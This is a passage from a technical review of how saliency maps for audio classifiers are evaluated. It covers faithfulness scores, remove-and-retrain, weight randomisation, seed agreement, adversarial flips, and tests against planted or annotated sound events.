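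They built a network that fits the standard murmur shapes to the loudness of a recording and shows the best fit along with its diagnosis. For comparison, they trained an ordinary convolutional network on mel spectrograms and displayed its Grad-CAM maps both over the spectrogram and as a strip that showed only the important times. After a short tutorial that included how to read a spectrogram, seven fourth- or fifth-year medical students worked through 40 cases between them.

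| Explanation | Cases | Cases in which the student trusted the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Murmur diagram | 14 | 12 |
| Strip of important times | 13 | 8 |
| Map over the spectrogram | 13 | 5 |

All but one of the students ranked the murmur diagram most convincing. One said the spectrogram did not make her trust the system "because I don't understand it myself". But another found spectrograms quite intuitive after the brief introduction, and a third thought spectrograms separated some murmurs better than the diagrams did. Part of the problem is therefore unfamiliarity, which training could reduce.

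Lim and colleagues call these results formative and not conclusive because they tested only seven students. They also used only cases that the networks had diagnosed correctly, so trust was always the right response, and the study could not show whether a map helps anyone catch a mistake. Nor does a student's trust show that a diagram is faithful to what the network did, since she may trust it because it looks like the ones in her textbook.

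A reader can conclude little from a map alone. One of the time strips, for example, marked the two heart sounds, scattered parts of the murmur and, oddly, the end of the recording. The network may have learned something from the way the recordings end, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place. One could check by silencing the end of the recording and running the network again. The usual faithfulness scores automate this kind of test.

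### Four scores, worked on two clips

The scores treat a saliency map as a mask $M$ and split each recording into a kept part, $M\odot X$, and a removed part, $(1-M)\odot X$. Let $p_n$ be the classifier's score for the chosen class on the whole of clip $n$, $k_n$ its score on the kept part and $r_n$ its score on the removed part. Paissan and colleagues describe these values as logits in one place, but their results all lie between 0 and 1, so they are presumably probabilities. Over $N$ clips, the scores are:

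- Faithfulness drop, $\text{FF}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n-r_n)$, the loss when the marked part is taken away. Higher is better.
- Average increase, $\text{AI}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_n \mathbf{1}[k_n>p_n]$, the percentage of clips whose kept part scores higher than the whole clip. Higher is better.
- Average drop, $\text{AD}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_n \max(0,\,p_n-k_n)/p_n$, the percentage of the score that is lost when only the marked part remains. Lower is better.
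- Input fidelity, the share of clips for which the kept part gets the same top class as the whole clip. Higher is better.

Suppose a method has produced masks for two recordings of dogs.

| | Whole | Kept part | Removed part | Whole minus removed | Kept above whole? | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip one | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes | 0% |
| Clip two | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | no | 25% |
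| Both clips | | | | FF = 0.35 | AI = 50% | AD = 12.5% |

Input fidelity also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the kept part of clip two gets 0.50 for "siren", its top class changes and the fidelity over both clips is 0.5. If no other class scores above 0.45, the top class stays the same and the fidelity is 1. In both cases, the score for the original class falls by a quarter.

The classifier still gives the removed part of clip two a score of 0.40. The mask may have missed evidence that the classifier used, or the clip may contain the same evidence twice, for example in two harmonics that are each enough for the classifier. FF is low in both cases, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong.

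A more serious weakness is that a mask equal to 1 everywhere, which explains nothing, scores well on every metric except AI. This mask keeps the whole clip, so $k_n=p_n$ for every clip, which gives a perfect input fidelity of 1 and a perfect average drop of 0. The removed part is silence, which makes FF about as large as it can be. AI is 0 because $k_n$ never exceeds $p_n$. As a check, Paissan and colleagues ran the full mask on clips with added white noise and got a fidelity of 1, an AD of 0, an AI of 0 and an FF of 0.34, slightly above L-MAC's 0.33.

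A tiny change to the full mask is enough to produce a high AI as well. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a fake method for photographs whose map is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0. Changing one corner pixel raises the score about as often as it lowers it, so on one standard network the fake method reached an AI of 45.5 per cent, compared with 5.9 for Grad-CAM and 24.8 for the best genuine method. Its average drop was 0.15 per cent.

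Poppi and colleagues propose a combined score that also penalises large maps, and the fake method scores close to zero on it. The penalty works for photographs of single objects but needs to be applied more carefully to sound, because rain or wind can fill the whole spectrogram, and a faithful map of such a clip may have to be large.

### What L-MAC's lead is worth

Paissan and colleagues used these scores for their main comparison. They trained a CNN14 on ESC-50 clips with added background noise, froze it, and tested the masks on two held-out parts of the collection. The classifier correctly labelled 78 per cent of clips in one part and 75 per cent in the other. All the masks in this table apply to the linear spectrogram.

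| Method | AI (higher is better) | AD (lower is better) | FF (higher is better) | Input fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 15.79 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 15.71 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 15.45 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Listen to Interpret, threshold 0.2 | 1.63 | 12.78 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.50 | 10.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| L-MAC | 36.25 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
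| L-MAC with the strongest fine-tuning | 23.00 | 4.42 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

L-MAC comes first on all four scores, but its training almost guarantees a good result. The loss for its decoder falls when $k_n$ rises and when $r_n$ falls. AI, AD and input fidelity depend on the classifier's output for the kept part, and FF depends on $r_n$. The decoder was therefore trained to optimize nearly the same quantities that the test measures, while the gradient methods were not. The test clips were new, so the result does show that the decoder can find high-scoring masks for sounds outside its training data. It is much weaker evidence that these masks mark what the classifier used on the whole clip.

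The gradient methods are also at a disadvantage because their masks make the recording very quiet. In the test with added white noise, the mean mask value was 0.016 for the plain gradient and 0.06 for L-MAC. A mask with the value 0.016 in every bin would turn the recording down by 36 dB. A classifier will rarely label an almost silent clip "dog", even if the few bins with high values are the right ones.

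Besides, a gradient map describes the effect of small changes to the full recording, not whether the marked bins would be enough on their own. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), whose application is consumer credit, traces conflicts between criteria to choices about what an explanation is meant to show about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that, and how to combine their results. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of bins at full strength for every method, say the top 5 per cent, and then compare the scores.

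In the white-noise test, Grad-CAM's AI was 8.87, against 83.62 for L-MAC. Quiet masks cannot explain this gap, because Grad-CAM's masks had a mean value of 0.18, three times that of L-MAC's.

But L-MAC's score of 83.62 is strange, because white noise had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 38.6 per cent. If the score refers to the class the classifier chose, as it does in training, the kept part must have made the classifier more confident in a wrong answer for at least 45 per cent of the clips. This could be a success, since an explanation of a mistake should isolate its cause. But white noise contains every frequency at every moment, so a mask can produce almost any sound by removing parts of it. The score can't distinguish between a decoder that found the evidence behind the wrong answer and one that created that evidence by removing everything around it.

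Mask size also affects a result in which L-MAC comes second to Grad-CAM. On city sounds from UrbanSound8K mixed with speech, Grad-CAM had the lower average drop (7.16 against 9.91) and the higher input fidelity (0.91 against 0.86). However, its masks had a mean of 0.61, while L-MAC's had a mean of 0.26. A mask that keeps the whole input gets perfect values on both scores, so readers need to know the mask size to interpret them.

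The absolute values in the main table may also be wrong. Most are about half those in a second table, for which Paissan and colleagues mixed pairs of ESC-50 clips. L-MAC's input fidelity, for example, is 0.42 in the main table and 0.81 in the second. Entropy, which measures how widely a map spreads over the bins, also halves. For the plain gradient, it is 5.48 in the main table and 11.06 in the second. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to maps spread evenly over about 240 and 64,000 bins. A real difference between the two sets of clips could explain the gap in fidelity, but a change of background is unlikely to explain such a large difference in spread. A program may have divided the totals by twice the number of clips. The ranking would then still hold, but L-MAC's true input fidelity on the noisy clips would be about 0.84.

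### Remove-and-retrain

All four scores give the classifier recordings with holes in them. When a score falls, the holes may be to blame and not the loss of evidence, since the classifier never met such recordings in training. A test called remove-and-retrain, which Paissan and colleagues borrow from image research, deals with this by training a new classifier:

1. Compute a map for every clip and remove the bins with the highest values, for example the top 10 per cent.
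2. Train a classifier on what remains and measure its accuracy.
3. Repeat this with larger percentages, and compare the results with those for randomly chosen bins.

If the maps mark important bins, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random removal. For L-MAC it did, averaged over three runs.

The result is reassuring, but random removal is a weak baseline. In Becker and colleagues' experiment with spoken digits, deleting the loudest samples hurt the classifier's performance about half as much as deleting the most relevant ones. A map that only marked the loudest bins would probably beat random removal here too.

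A retrained classifier can also use different evidence from the original. Suppose the original network recognises barking by its harmonic at 400 Hz, and a faithful map marks this harmonic. Once it is removed, the new network can learn to use the harmonic at 800 Hz with almost the same accuracy, so a correct map fails the test. García-Peguinho and colleagues also cite work showing that a model may infer the class from the shape of the mask. If the map of every siren cuts out a wavy stripe, the new network can learn to recognise sirens by the hole, and a good map again appears to have removed little information. Remove-and-retrain measures whether the marked bins contain information about the class that the rest of the recording lacks.

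*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* tests saliency maps by retraining a classifier with whole frequency bands removed. The classifier monitors machines by learning from recordings of normal operation and giving unusual sounds a high score. The researchers replaced bands of the spectrogram with zeros, such as 0 to 1,600 Hz or 1,600 to 3,200 Hz, retrained and retested the model each time, and recorded how much its predictions changed. They then averaged each saliency map within the same bands and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the changes in prediction. Occlusion agreed best with the retraining results, while the gradient-based methods often failed to match them.

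Recordings with 16,000 samples a second contain frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, which gives only five bands of this width. With five items, 8 of the 120 possible orders give a rank correlation of 0.8 or more, so chance would produce such a value about 7 per cent of the time. One high correlation is therefore weak evidence, and the result has to hold across many machines. It is also unsurprising that occlusion did best, because it removes part of the input and records the change in the score, which is almost what the test does, apart from the retraining.

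### Weight randomisation

Another test is to replace the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compute the map again at each step. The randomized network can no longer recognize the sound of a dog, so a map that explains the trained network should change. If it stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned.

Paissan and colleagues compared the maps before and after randomisation using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. L-MAC's maps quickly became less similar to the originals once the randomisation reached the fifth convolutional block. Grad-CAM's maps stayed practically unchanged.

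This is a problem for the faithfulness scores, because Grad-CAM ranked just below L-MAC and its fine-tuned versions on three of the four (AI, FF and input fidelity). A possible explanation is that even random filters respond where the spectrogram has energy, so Grad-CAM maps mostly follow the loud parts of the recording. Keeping the loud parts of a clip preserves much of what any classifier could use, so a map can score fairly well without containing much information about the particular classifier.

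L-MAC's success in this test doesn't prove much either. Its decoder learned to produce maps from the hidden-layer activations of one trained network. Randomizing the weights of those layers gives the decoder activations unlike those it was trained on, so its maps would probably change greatly even if the original ones were wrong. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the classifier, but passing it doesn't show that a map is correct.

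### Circular scoring

Masking methods and faithfulness scores both must replace the removed bins with something, and if they use the same fill, the score is biased towards the map. For example, a classifier might give a clip of a bark and a passing engine a probability of 0.90 for "dog". Replacing the bark with silence lowers this to 0.30, and replacing the engine with silence lowers it to 0.70. With noise as the fill, the probability is 0.70 without the bark and 0.40 without the engine, perhaps because the noise that replaces the engine hides the quieter parts of the bark.

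Occlusion with silence ranks the bark first, since the drops are 0.60 and 0.20. Occlusion with noise ranks the engine first, since the drops are 0.20 and 0.50. Now score both maps by removing the sound that each ranks first:

| | Drop when the test uses silence | Drop when the test uses noise |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with silence | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Map made with noise | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Each map scores best when it is tested with the same fill that was used to make it. A researcher who uses silence for both steps will therefore conclude that silence is the better fill, while one who uses noise for both will conclude that noise is better. Neither experiment can show which sound the classifier relied on in the original recording.

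L-MAC's comparison has this problem as well. The scores multiply the spectrogram by $M$ or $1-M$, which turns removed bins into silence, and L-MAC's training does the same. The plain gradient uses no fill. García-Peguinho and colleagues, citing earlier research, add that one can produce any ranking by choosing suitable test settings. They also acknowledge that correcting for the effect of a fill runs into the same problem, because checking the correction requires a faithfulness score, which also depends on a fill.

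Scoring every map with several fills would help. If a map ranks first with silence, average sound and noise, a matching fill alone can't explain its rank. Recordings with a planted cause provide a stronger test, because the experimenter knows in advance which part of the sound should matter.

### Do copies of a model produce the same map?

Another check is whether an explanation method gives consistent results, which requires neither a correct answer nor a fill for the scoring. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, 2025) compare this with testing a measuring instrument. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions, and valid if the result is right. They studied reliability by training copies of one model with different random seeds and comparing the maps.

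The model was wav2vec2, which takes the waveform of a recording and has already learned general features of speech from unlabelled audio. Its convolutional front end turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a transformer then processes the sequence of embeddings. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model with nine seeds for each of three tasks: identifying the speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people is speaking, and naming the action, object and location in a short command. The front end stayed fixed, so all nine copies passed identical embeddings to the transformer.

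For each pair of copies, the measure takes the 20 per cent of positions with the highest values in both maps and counts how many they share:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_{i,n}\cap T_{j,n}|}{|T_{i,n}|},$$

where $T_{i,n}$ is the set of top positions for copy $i$ on recording $n$. If a map has 100 positions, each copy has 20 top positions. Sharing 9 of them gives an agreement of 0.45, and unrelated maps would share 4 on average, or 0.2. Nine copies form 36 pairs.

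Shen and colleagues tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, LIME and feature ablation (also called occlusion). They computed maps for the waveform, the spectrogram and the embeddings. LIME and feature ablation masked 10-millisecond stretches of the waveform.

The copies gave almost identical answers, with accuracies between 99.0 and 99.9 per cent, but agreement between their maps was mostly below 0.6. Even integrated gradients, generally the most reliable method, stayed below 0.5 on most tasks. It reached a median of about 0.7 for gender when applied to the embeddings, but with a wide spread between pairs. LIME was barely better than shuffled maps in most cases.

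The pattern hardly changed when Shen and colleagues combined the values within each 20-millisecond frame or each word, although this might be expected to average out the small differences. For the command tasks, the agreement still did not exceed 0.6.

Agreement became much higher only for the commands, and only when LIME and occlusion masked whole words. Within the commands, results were less consistent for the location than for the action and the object. Shen and colleagues suggest that this may be related to redundant cues in the words. For gender and speaker, masking whole words did not give consistently reliable maps. This makes sense because a voice is recognisable in every word, while the model has to pick up particular words to recognise a command like "turn up the heat".

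### Is the method unreliable, or do the models differ?

Low agreement between the copies' maps counts against an explanation method only if all the copies use the same evidence. Models can give the same answers from different evidence, as Vielhaben and colleagues' two gender classifiers partly did. If two copies of wav2vec2 identify a speaker from different vowels, a perfect explanation method should return different maps. Shen and colleagues assume that their copies use the same evidence because they start from the same pretrained network and give nearly the same answers. Yet to explain the low agreement on gender and speaker, they suggest that models may use redundant clues spread over the whole utterance, which would allow different copies to rely on different clues.

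For the commands, however, the evidence suggests that the methods caused the disagreement. Adding up fine-grained values within each word gave low agreement, while masking the same words directly, with the same models and recordings, gave high agreement. If the copies had relied on different words, masking whole words should also have given low agreement. Shen and colleagues suspect that each tiny piece of sound has so little effect that noise dominates the fine-grained values, and adding them up apparently doesn't remove this noise.

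LIME's random masks also cause disagreement between maps. Mishra and colleagues needed about 50,000 masks to get reasonably repeatable maps with only ten units, and a three-second command divided into 10-millisecond stretches has 300. Two runs of LIME on the same copy of wav2vec2 might therefore disagree almost as much as runs on two different copies. Running LIME twice on one copy would show how much of the disagreement comes from the masks.

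Gradients and integrated gradients return the same map every time for a given copy of the model, so they need a different check. One could remove the parts of the input that the first copy's map marks and measure how far the second copy's score falls, then repeat this with the second copy's own map. If the score falls further with its own map, the two copies probably differ. If it falls equally with both, the maps probably mark different pieces of the same redundant evidence. Without such a test, the low agreement for gender and speaker remains ambiguous.

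High agreement would not prove that a map is correct either. A program that ignores the classifier and marks the loudest fifth of every recording would reach an agreement of 1 for any pair of models. Randomising the classifier's weights would reveal the problem, because the program's maps would stay the same, so it makes sense to run both tests.

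## What do tests with a known answer show?

An experimenter can avoid some of this ambiguity by arranging in advance what the classifier's decision will depend on. For example, she can add a bark to a roadside recording that has no dog in it and confirm that the classifier's answer changes to "dog". A saliency map for "dog" that leaves out the bark is then hard to defend. Researchers have built several tests on this idea, and they differ in how much the experimenter knows. She knows what caused the answer to change if she changed one part of the recording herself, but if she has only a note that a dog barks between the third and fourth seconds, she doesn't know whether the classifier used the bark.

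### Drawings and faint changes on a singing detector

Praher and colleagues tested LIME, which masks random combinations of units and fits a weighted sum to the classifier's scores. Their classifier was a neural network that detected singing in 1.6-second excerpts and was wrong about 11.5 per cent of the time. They divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangles, five along the time axis and four along the frequency axis.

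They began with instrumental excerpts and drew crude shapes on the spectrograms until the detector reported singing. In the examples they show, the maps looked right: LIME's three highest-ranked rectangles fell on the drawings, and its weighted sum fitted the detector's scores fairly well.

The harder test used adversarial examples, which are inputs with faint changes that are meant to be imperceptible to a listener but flip the detector's answer. Such a change can extend over the whole spectrogram, so Praher and colleagues cut it into the same 20 rectangles and added only some of the pieces to the original excerpt. If LIME's top three rectangles explain the new answer, adding the three pieces in them should be enough to flip the detector's answer. The team then tried the pieces in all rectangles with a positive weight and compared these with an equal number of pieces chosen by size alone.

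| Flip | Change made to | LIME's top three | All with positive weight | Same number, largest pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singing to singing | waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing to singing | spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to no singing | waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to no singing | spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

Choosing by size did better in every row, and also for almost every fixed number of pieces from 1 to 20. It requires subtracting a clean copy of the recording, which nobody has in ordinary use, so it is not a rival explanation method, but it proves that a better choice of rectangles existed. In the last row, even the largest pieces reproduced only 55 per cent of the flips. In many excerpts the flip also needed pieces from outside the selection, so some flips have no short explanation.

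To give LIME an easier target, Praher and colleagues kept only the largest one, three or five pieces of each change and used the excerpts in which these alone still flipped the answer. They then asked LIME for the same number of rectangles. When only one rectangle was altered, LIME ranked it first in less than half of the excerpts, which is still better than the 5 per cent expected from random guessing. The weighted sum fit only slightly better for correct maps than for wrong ones, and the two ranges overlapped heavily, so a user can't rely on a good fit to recognise a correct map.

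The test can fail a correct explanation, because the part of the input that contributes most to the score may not be the part that caused the flip. Suppose an instrumental excerpt has an output of 0.45, of which a violin passage in one rectangle contributes 0.30. A faint change in another rectangle adds 0.10, raising the output to 0.55, above the detector's threshold of 0.51. LIME masks whole rectangles, music and change together, so it should give the violin 0.30 and the altered rectangle perhaps 0.10. This correctly explains the output of 0.55, but it fails the test because the violin did not cause the flip. Subtracting LIME's map of the original excerpt from its map of the altered one would have made the test fairer by removing the violin and leaving the change.

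This could also explain why the crude drawings were so easy to find. A drawing may supply most of the score by itself, while a faint change adds just enough to change the prediction. Sampling error is another possible reason for LIME's misses. Praher and colleagues used 8,192 masks per excerpt, which a preliminary check suggested was enough, but Mishra and colleagues needed far more masks with only half as many units.

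### The same test on photographs

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) extended the study to photographs in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*. They also repeat the spectrogram results for the singing detector and add the sample sizes for the easier test. Altering a single rectangle flipped the detector's prediction for only 52 excerpts, compared with 146 for three rectangles and 215 for five, so the finding that LIME located the single rectangle less than half the time is based on few cases.

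For photographs, they used five standard image networks and 13 explanation methods: LIME, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and nine smoothed versions of the last three. They divided each picture into either 16 squares or patches of similar pixels, and scored each square or patch by the average absolute value of the map inside it. This let them compare gradient maps with LIME on equal terms.

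LIME's top three units reproduced 38 to 69 per cent of the flips with patches, depending on the network, and 14 to 41 per cent with squares. Part of this gap arises simply because the program produced only about 11 patches per picture, so three patches cover more of it than three of the 16 squares. However, LIME also did better with patches when Hoedt and colleagues compared equal percentages of units, whereas integrated gradients and the plain gradient did better with squares.

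All the methods did at least about as well as choosing by size on photographs, while LIME did clearly worse than that on the singing detector. These results don't establish that LIME suits images better than sound, because the experiments differed in other ways. The audio experiment used only rectangles, which cut across sounds much as squares cut across objects, and it had two classes instead of a thousand. It also included no gradient method, so the results don't show whether integrated gradients would have found the faint changes in music.

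SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave mixed results. It raised the plain gradient's rate from 27 to 34 per cent for one network and lowered it from 58 to 54 per cent for another. Hoedt and colleagues recommend comparing several methods on any new task because their ranking changes between domains.

### Planting a cough

A flip shows what changed the classifier's answer for one recording. An experimenter can also plant a cause in the training data so that the classifier learns to depend on it. In a collection of emotional speech, Bolaños and colleagues added a cough at a random moment to every utterance labelled "happy" and to no others, then trained a network to recognise four emotions.

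They measured the network's success with the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen happy utterance gets a higher score for "happy" than a randomly chosen utterance of another kind. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.761 without coughs and 0.943 with coughs, so it had learned to use them.

AUC can also rate a map, as the probability that a segment inside the event has a higher map value than a segment outside it. Suppose the cough covers two segments with values 0.9 and 0.4, and three other segments have values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The cough segment has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. For the planted coughs, maps from the random-forest version of LIME had an average AUC of 0.92.

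Bolaños and colleagues also made a saliency map of one altered recording using a second network, trained on the original data. The map was highest on the word "great", with smaller peaks on other approving phrases and some weight on the cough. This shows that the method does not simply mark any sudden sound, but the comparison covers only one recording, and a count over the whole test set would have been more convincing.

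The coughs did not replace the other evidence, which weakens the test. A network trained without coughs already did much better than chance, so the network trained with them may still use a cheerful voice in some utterances. In that case, a map that marks both the voice and the cough could be correct and still score below 1.

### Bursts of noise in speech

Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, removed this uncertainty by training a CNN14 only to detect whether a planted sound was present. The sound was a burst of random noise, with random start and end times, that they added to recorded sentences. The speech does not help with this task, so a correct map should highlight the burst.

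The map comes from GradSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that uses several randomly chosen baselines. In the printed example, the high values lie within the boundaries of the burst. This result is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it covers only one recording and includes no score.

A program that ignored the network and marked the loudest bins could also pass this test. The paper describes the noise as standard Gaussian, which normally means an average power of 1. If the speech waveform lies between −1 and 1, as is common, typical speech has a power of about 0.01, which would make the burst 20 dB louder than the voice. Bursts quieter than the speech would be a better test.

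Although the map looked right, Gupta and colleagues report that such maps typically get a poor faithfulness score (the drop in the class score when the marked part is taken away). This happens because the mask makes the burst quieter but doesn't remove it. A mask value of 0.9 throughout the burst leaves a tenth of its magnitude, a reduction of 20 dB. If the burst was 20 dB louder than the speech, it is now about as loud as the speech, and the network can still detect it.

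### Averaging a map over phonemes

Gupta and colleagues solved the problem of leftover noise by marking whole stretches of sound. For the burst, one could fill in the box between its start and end. For speech, they used phonemes as the boxes. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set small map values to zero and, for some classifiers, take absolute values.
2. Run a speech-recognition program that estimates which phoneme is sounding in each frame, and note where each phoneme starts and ends.
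3. Average or add up the map values inside each phoneme, over all frequencies.
4. Keep the phonemes with the highest results, and set the mask to 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

The result shows which times mattered but no longer which frequencies. The method was applied to two networks that distinguish real from synthetic speech with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. Each network was trained on 10,000 real sentences and on synthetic ones from one speech generator, either Tacotron 2 or FastSpeech 2.

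The table gives the average of the same faithfulness score, on which higher is better.

| Map | Tacotron 2 | FastSpeech 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients, by phoneme | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| GradSHAP | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| GradSHAP, by phoneme | 0.052 | 0.396 |
| Plain gradient, by phoneme | 0.015 | 0.352 |
| Phonemes chosen at random | 0.037 | 0.27 |

For FastSpeech 2, phonemes chosen at random, without any map, reach 0.27. Most of the gain from 0.001 to 0.35 therefore comes from removing whole pieces of speech, which disturbs the network wherever the pieces lie. The map adds the other 0.08. For Tacotron 2, integrated gradients did nearly three times as well as random choice, while the plain gradient did worse.

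Gupta and colleagues also used different settings for the two generators, averaging the values for one and adding them up for the other, because each choice gave better scores there. Adding up favours long phonemes, and removing those takes out more sound. To check for this, they compared masks that keep the same fraction of a recording, and they report that the advantage over random choice remained. Still, choosing settings by the same score they report makes the result look better than it is.

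This part of the work has no known answer because nobody knows which phonemes reveal that a voice is synthetic. The maps ranked fricatives such as "s" highly, which is plausible because Gupta and colleagues say that, in their experience, speech generators often have trouble with these sounds. A direct test would replace the fricatives in real recordings with synthetic ones and see whether the network's classification changes.

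### Sounds with marked times

Planting causes takes work, so many researchers use recordings in which people have already marked when each sound starts and stops. Bolaños and colleagues built such a benchmark from five data sets. They divided each recording into 0.1-second segments and computed the AUC of every map against the marked times.

| Task | Classifier | Recordings explained | Better fill |
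|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the word "little" in read speech | small network on wav2vec2 features | 50 | no clear difference |
| Count the bass-drum hits in a sequence of ten drum sounds | similar, with a recurrent layer | 50 | noise |
| Detect music | AST | 52 | zeros |
| Detect speech | AST | 71 | zeros |
| Detect dogs | AST | 44 | zeros |

Every method did far better than chance on every task. For the word "little", the average AUC was almost 1 with LIME, KernelSHAP and the random forest, whichever fill was used. This is strong evidence, because an accidental match would require the map and the classifier to be wrong in the same way. A program that marked loud sounds could not get this score either, since "little" is no louder than the words around it.

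The maps for the other tasks had lower scores, at least partly because of the annotations. A bass drum is loudest when struck and then fades, but the annotation covers the whole sound, including a nearly silent tail. When Bolaños and colleagues kept only the first quarter of a second of each marked hit, the AUC of their best method rose to nearly 1. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, which suggests that overly long annotations can still be used to find the better method, even if they make its score too low. They could make this correction only because they knew which part of a drum hit matters, and nobody knows this in advance for a barking dog or a piece of music.

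The tests covered only recordings that the classifier had labelled correctly and, for the three AST tasks, only the half with the highest scores. This makes sense for the test, since a classifier that gives the wrong answer may well be using something else. But the results therefore describe easy cases, while people tend to want an explanation when a classifier is wrong or unsure.

The benchmark also exposes a problem with faithfulness scores. On the drum recordings, KernelSHAP ranked best by the faithfulness score that Bolaños and colleagues computed, but worst when compared with the marked times. The two measures showed different trends whether the researchers masked 1 per cent of the segments or 50. The drum annotations are unusually trustworthy, because the researchers assembled the recordings themselves and the network counted the hits with 97 per cent accuracy. The faithfulness score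 therefore seems more likely to be misleading here than the marked times.

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, applied LIME to a phoneme recogniser, using speech recordings with even finer annotations, in which experts had marked each phoneme. When they masked stretches of time, LIME ranked the correct stretch among its top three in 96 per cent of cases. This measure is lenient, since it accepts a map that ranks two wrong stretches first. But the contrast with the singing detector fits the earlier explanation, because masking a phoneme removes most of the evidence for it, and LIME seems to locate a cause of that size reliably.

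*Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (Dumpis and Virtanen, 2026) tested integrated gradients on artificial mixtures of household sounds with known start and end times. The classifier covered ten sounds and had learned only which sounds a clip contains, not when they occur. The highest point of the map fell inside the right event 82.6 per cent of the time. The map as a whole matched the event much less closely, with a mean intersection over union of 0.39. This measure is the time that the map and the event share, divided by the total time that either covers. If both last four seconds, 0.39 means that they share about 2.2 seconds.

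The maps did substantially better than random maps and maps that follow the energy of the sound. The second comparison, which few other studies of audio maps include, shows that integrated gradients does not merely mark loud moments. Maps of this kind are good for finding roughly where an event happens, but they locate its beginning and end poorly.

### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

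The tests with marked times don't check frequency, because the labels give only the time of each sound. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* checks frequency by removing five frequency bands in turn from the sounds of 14 types of machine, such as fans, valves and toy trains, and comparing each map with the effect of the removals.

The bands did affect the classifier's performance. On one group of machines, it distinguished faulty from normal recordings with an AUC of 73.5 per cent. Removing the lowest band (below 1,600 Hz) reduced this to 63.0 per cent, while removing the highest (above 6,400 Hz) raised it to 76.8 per cent, so the way the classifier used high frequencies had apparently worsened its performance. On a second group of machines, removing either band lowered the AUC.

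The table shows the rank correlation between the maps and the effect of removing bands.

| Method | Overall | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion ranked first for nine of the 14 machines, though the paper acknowledges that the test favors it by design. This advantage may be larger than it appears. The paper's overview says that the researchers retrained the classifier for each missing band, but its formula for the change in output compares the outputs for the original and masked spectrograms and includes no retraining step. Without retraining, the reference is itself an occlusion map with very large patches.

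The results for the other three methods are more informative, because the test does not favour any of them so directly. Integrated gradients showed only moderate agreement, even though its baseline and the test's fill were both zeros, which should have helped. Grad-CAM's results ranged from excellent for toy cars to negative for toy trains, where its maps tended to put the bands in the wrong order. Its coarse grid may be the cause. SmoothGrad came last overall. The paper suggests that averaging over noise blurs the details of the spectrum, but it does not report results for the plain gradient, so readers cannot tell whether the smoothing did any harm.

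The paper's p-values are hard to reconcile with its correlations. For SmoothGrad, it reports a correlation of 0.751 with a p-value of 0.542 for valves, and a correlation of 0.090 with a p-value that rounds to zero for bandsaws. With equal numbers of recordings, the larger correlation should have the smaller p-value. The broad difference between occlusion and the other methods would probably remain after a correction, but the figures for individual machines deserve less confidence.

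### When a map and an annotation disagree

A test that compares a saliency map with the marked times of a sound event checks both whether the classifier used the event and whether the map shows what the classifier used. A good match suggests that both are true, but a mismatch does not show which one is false. If the classifier used only the onset of a bark, or birdsong in the background, a correct map would mark only that part of the recording and score lower.

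Longer events also collect more of a map's total by chance. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for language models that accept audio, corrects for this with a density ratio, which divides the share of the map inside an event by the share of the recording that the event fills. An event that fills a tenth of the clip and receives half of the map's total has a ratio of 5, and an evenly spread map has a ratio of 1. *TRACE* also reports separate figures for the target, for distracting sounds and for the time outside any marked event. When the target scores low, these figures give some indication of where the rest of the map went, but not whether the model relied on those parts of the recording or the map misrepresents what the model used.

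The correction matters for a classifier of children's lung sounds. In *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026), 80 per cent of the positive values in the occlusion maps fell inside the events that physicians had marked, but these events filled 70 per cent of the clip, so the density ratio was only 1.14. For a second task, the figures were 67 and 63 per cent, and the ratio was 1.06.

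Yet when the researchers deleted parts of the recording in the order given by a map, the classifier's score fell considerably faster than when they deleted parts at random. So the maps can show places that influence the classifier while barely favouring the places physicians consider important.

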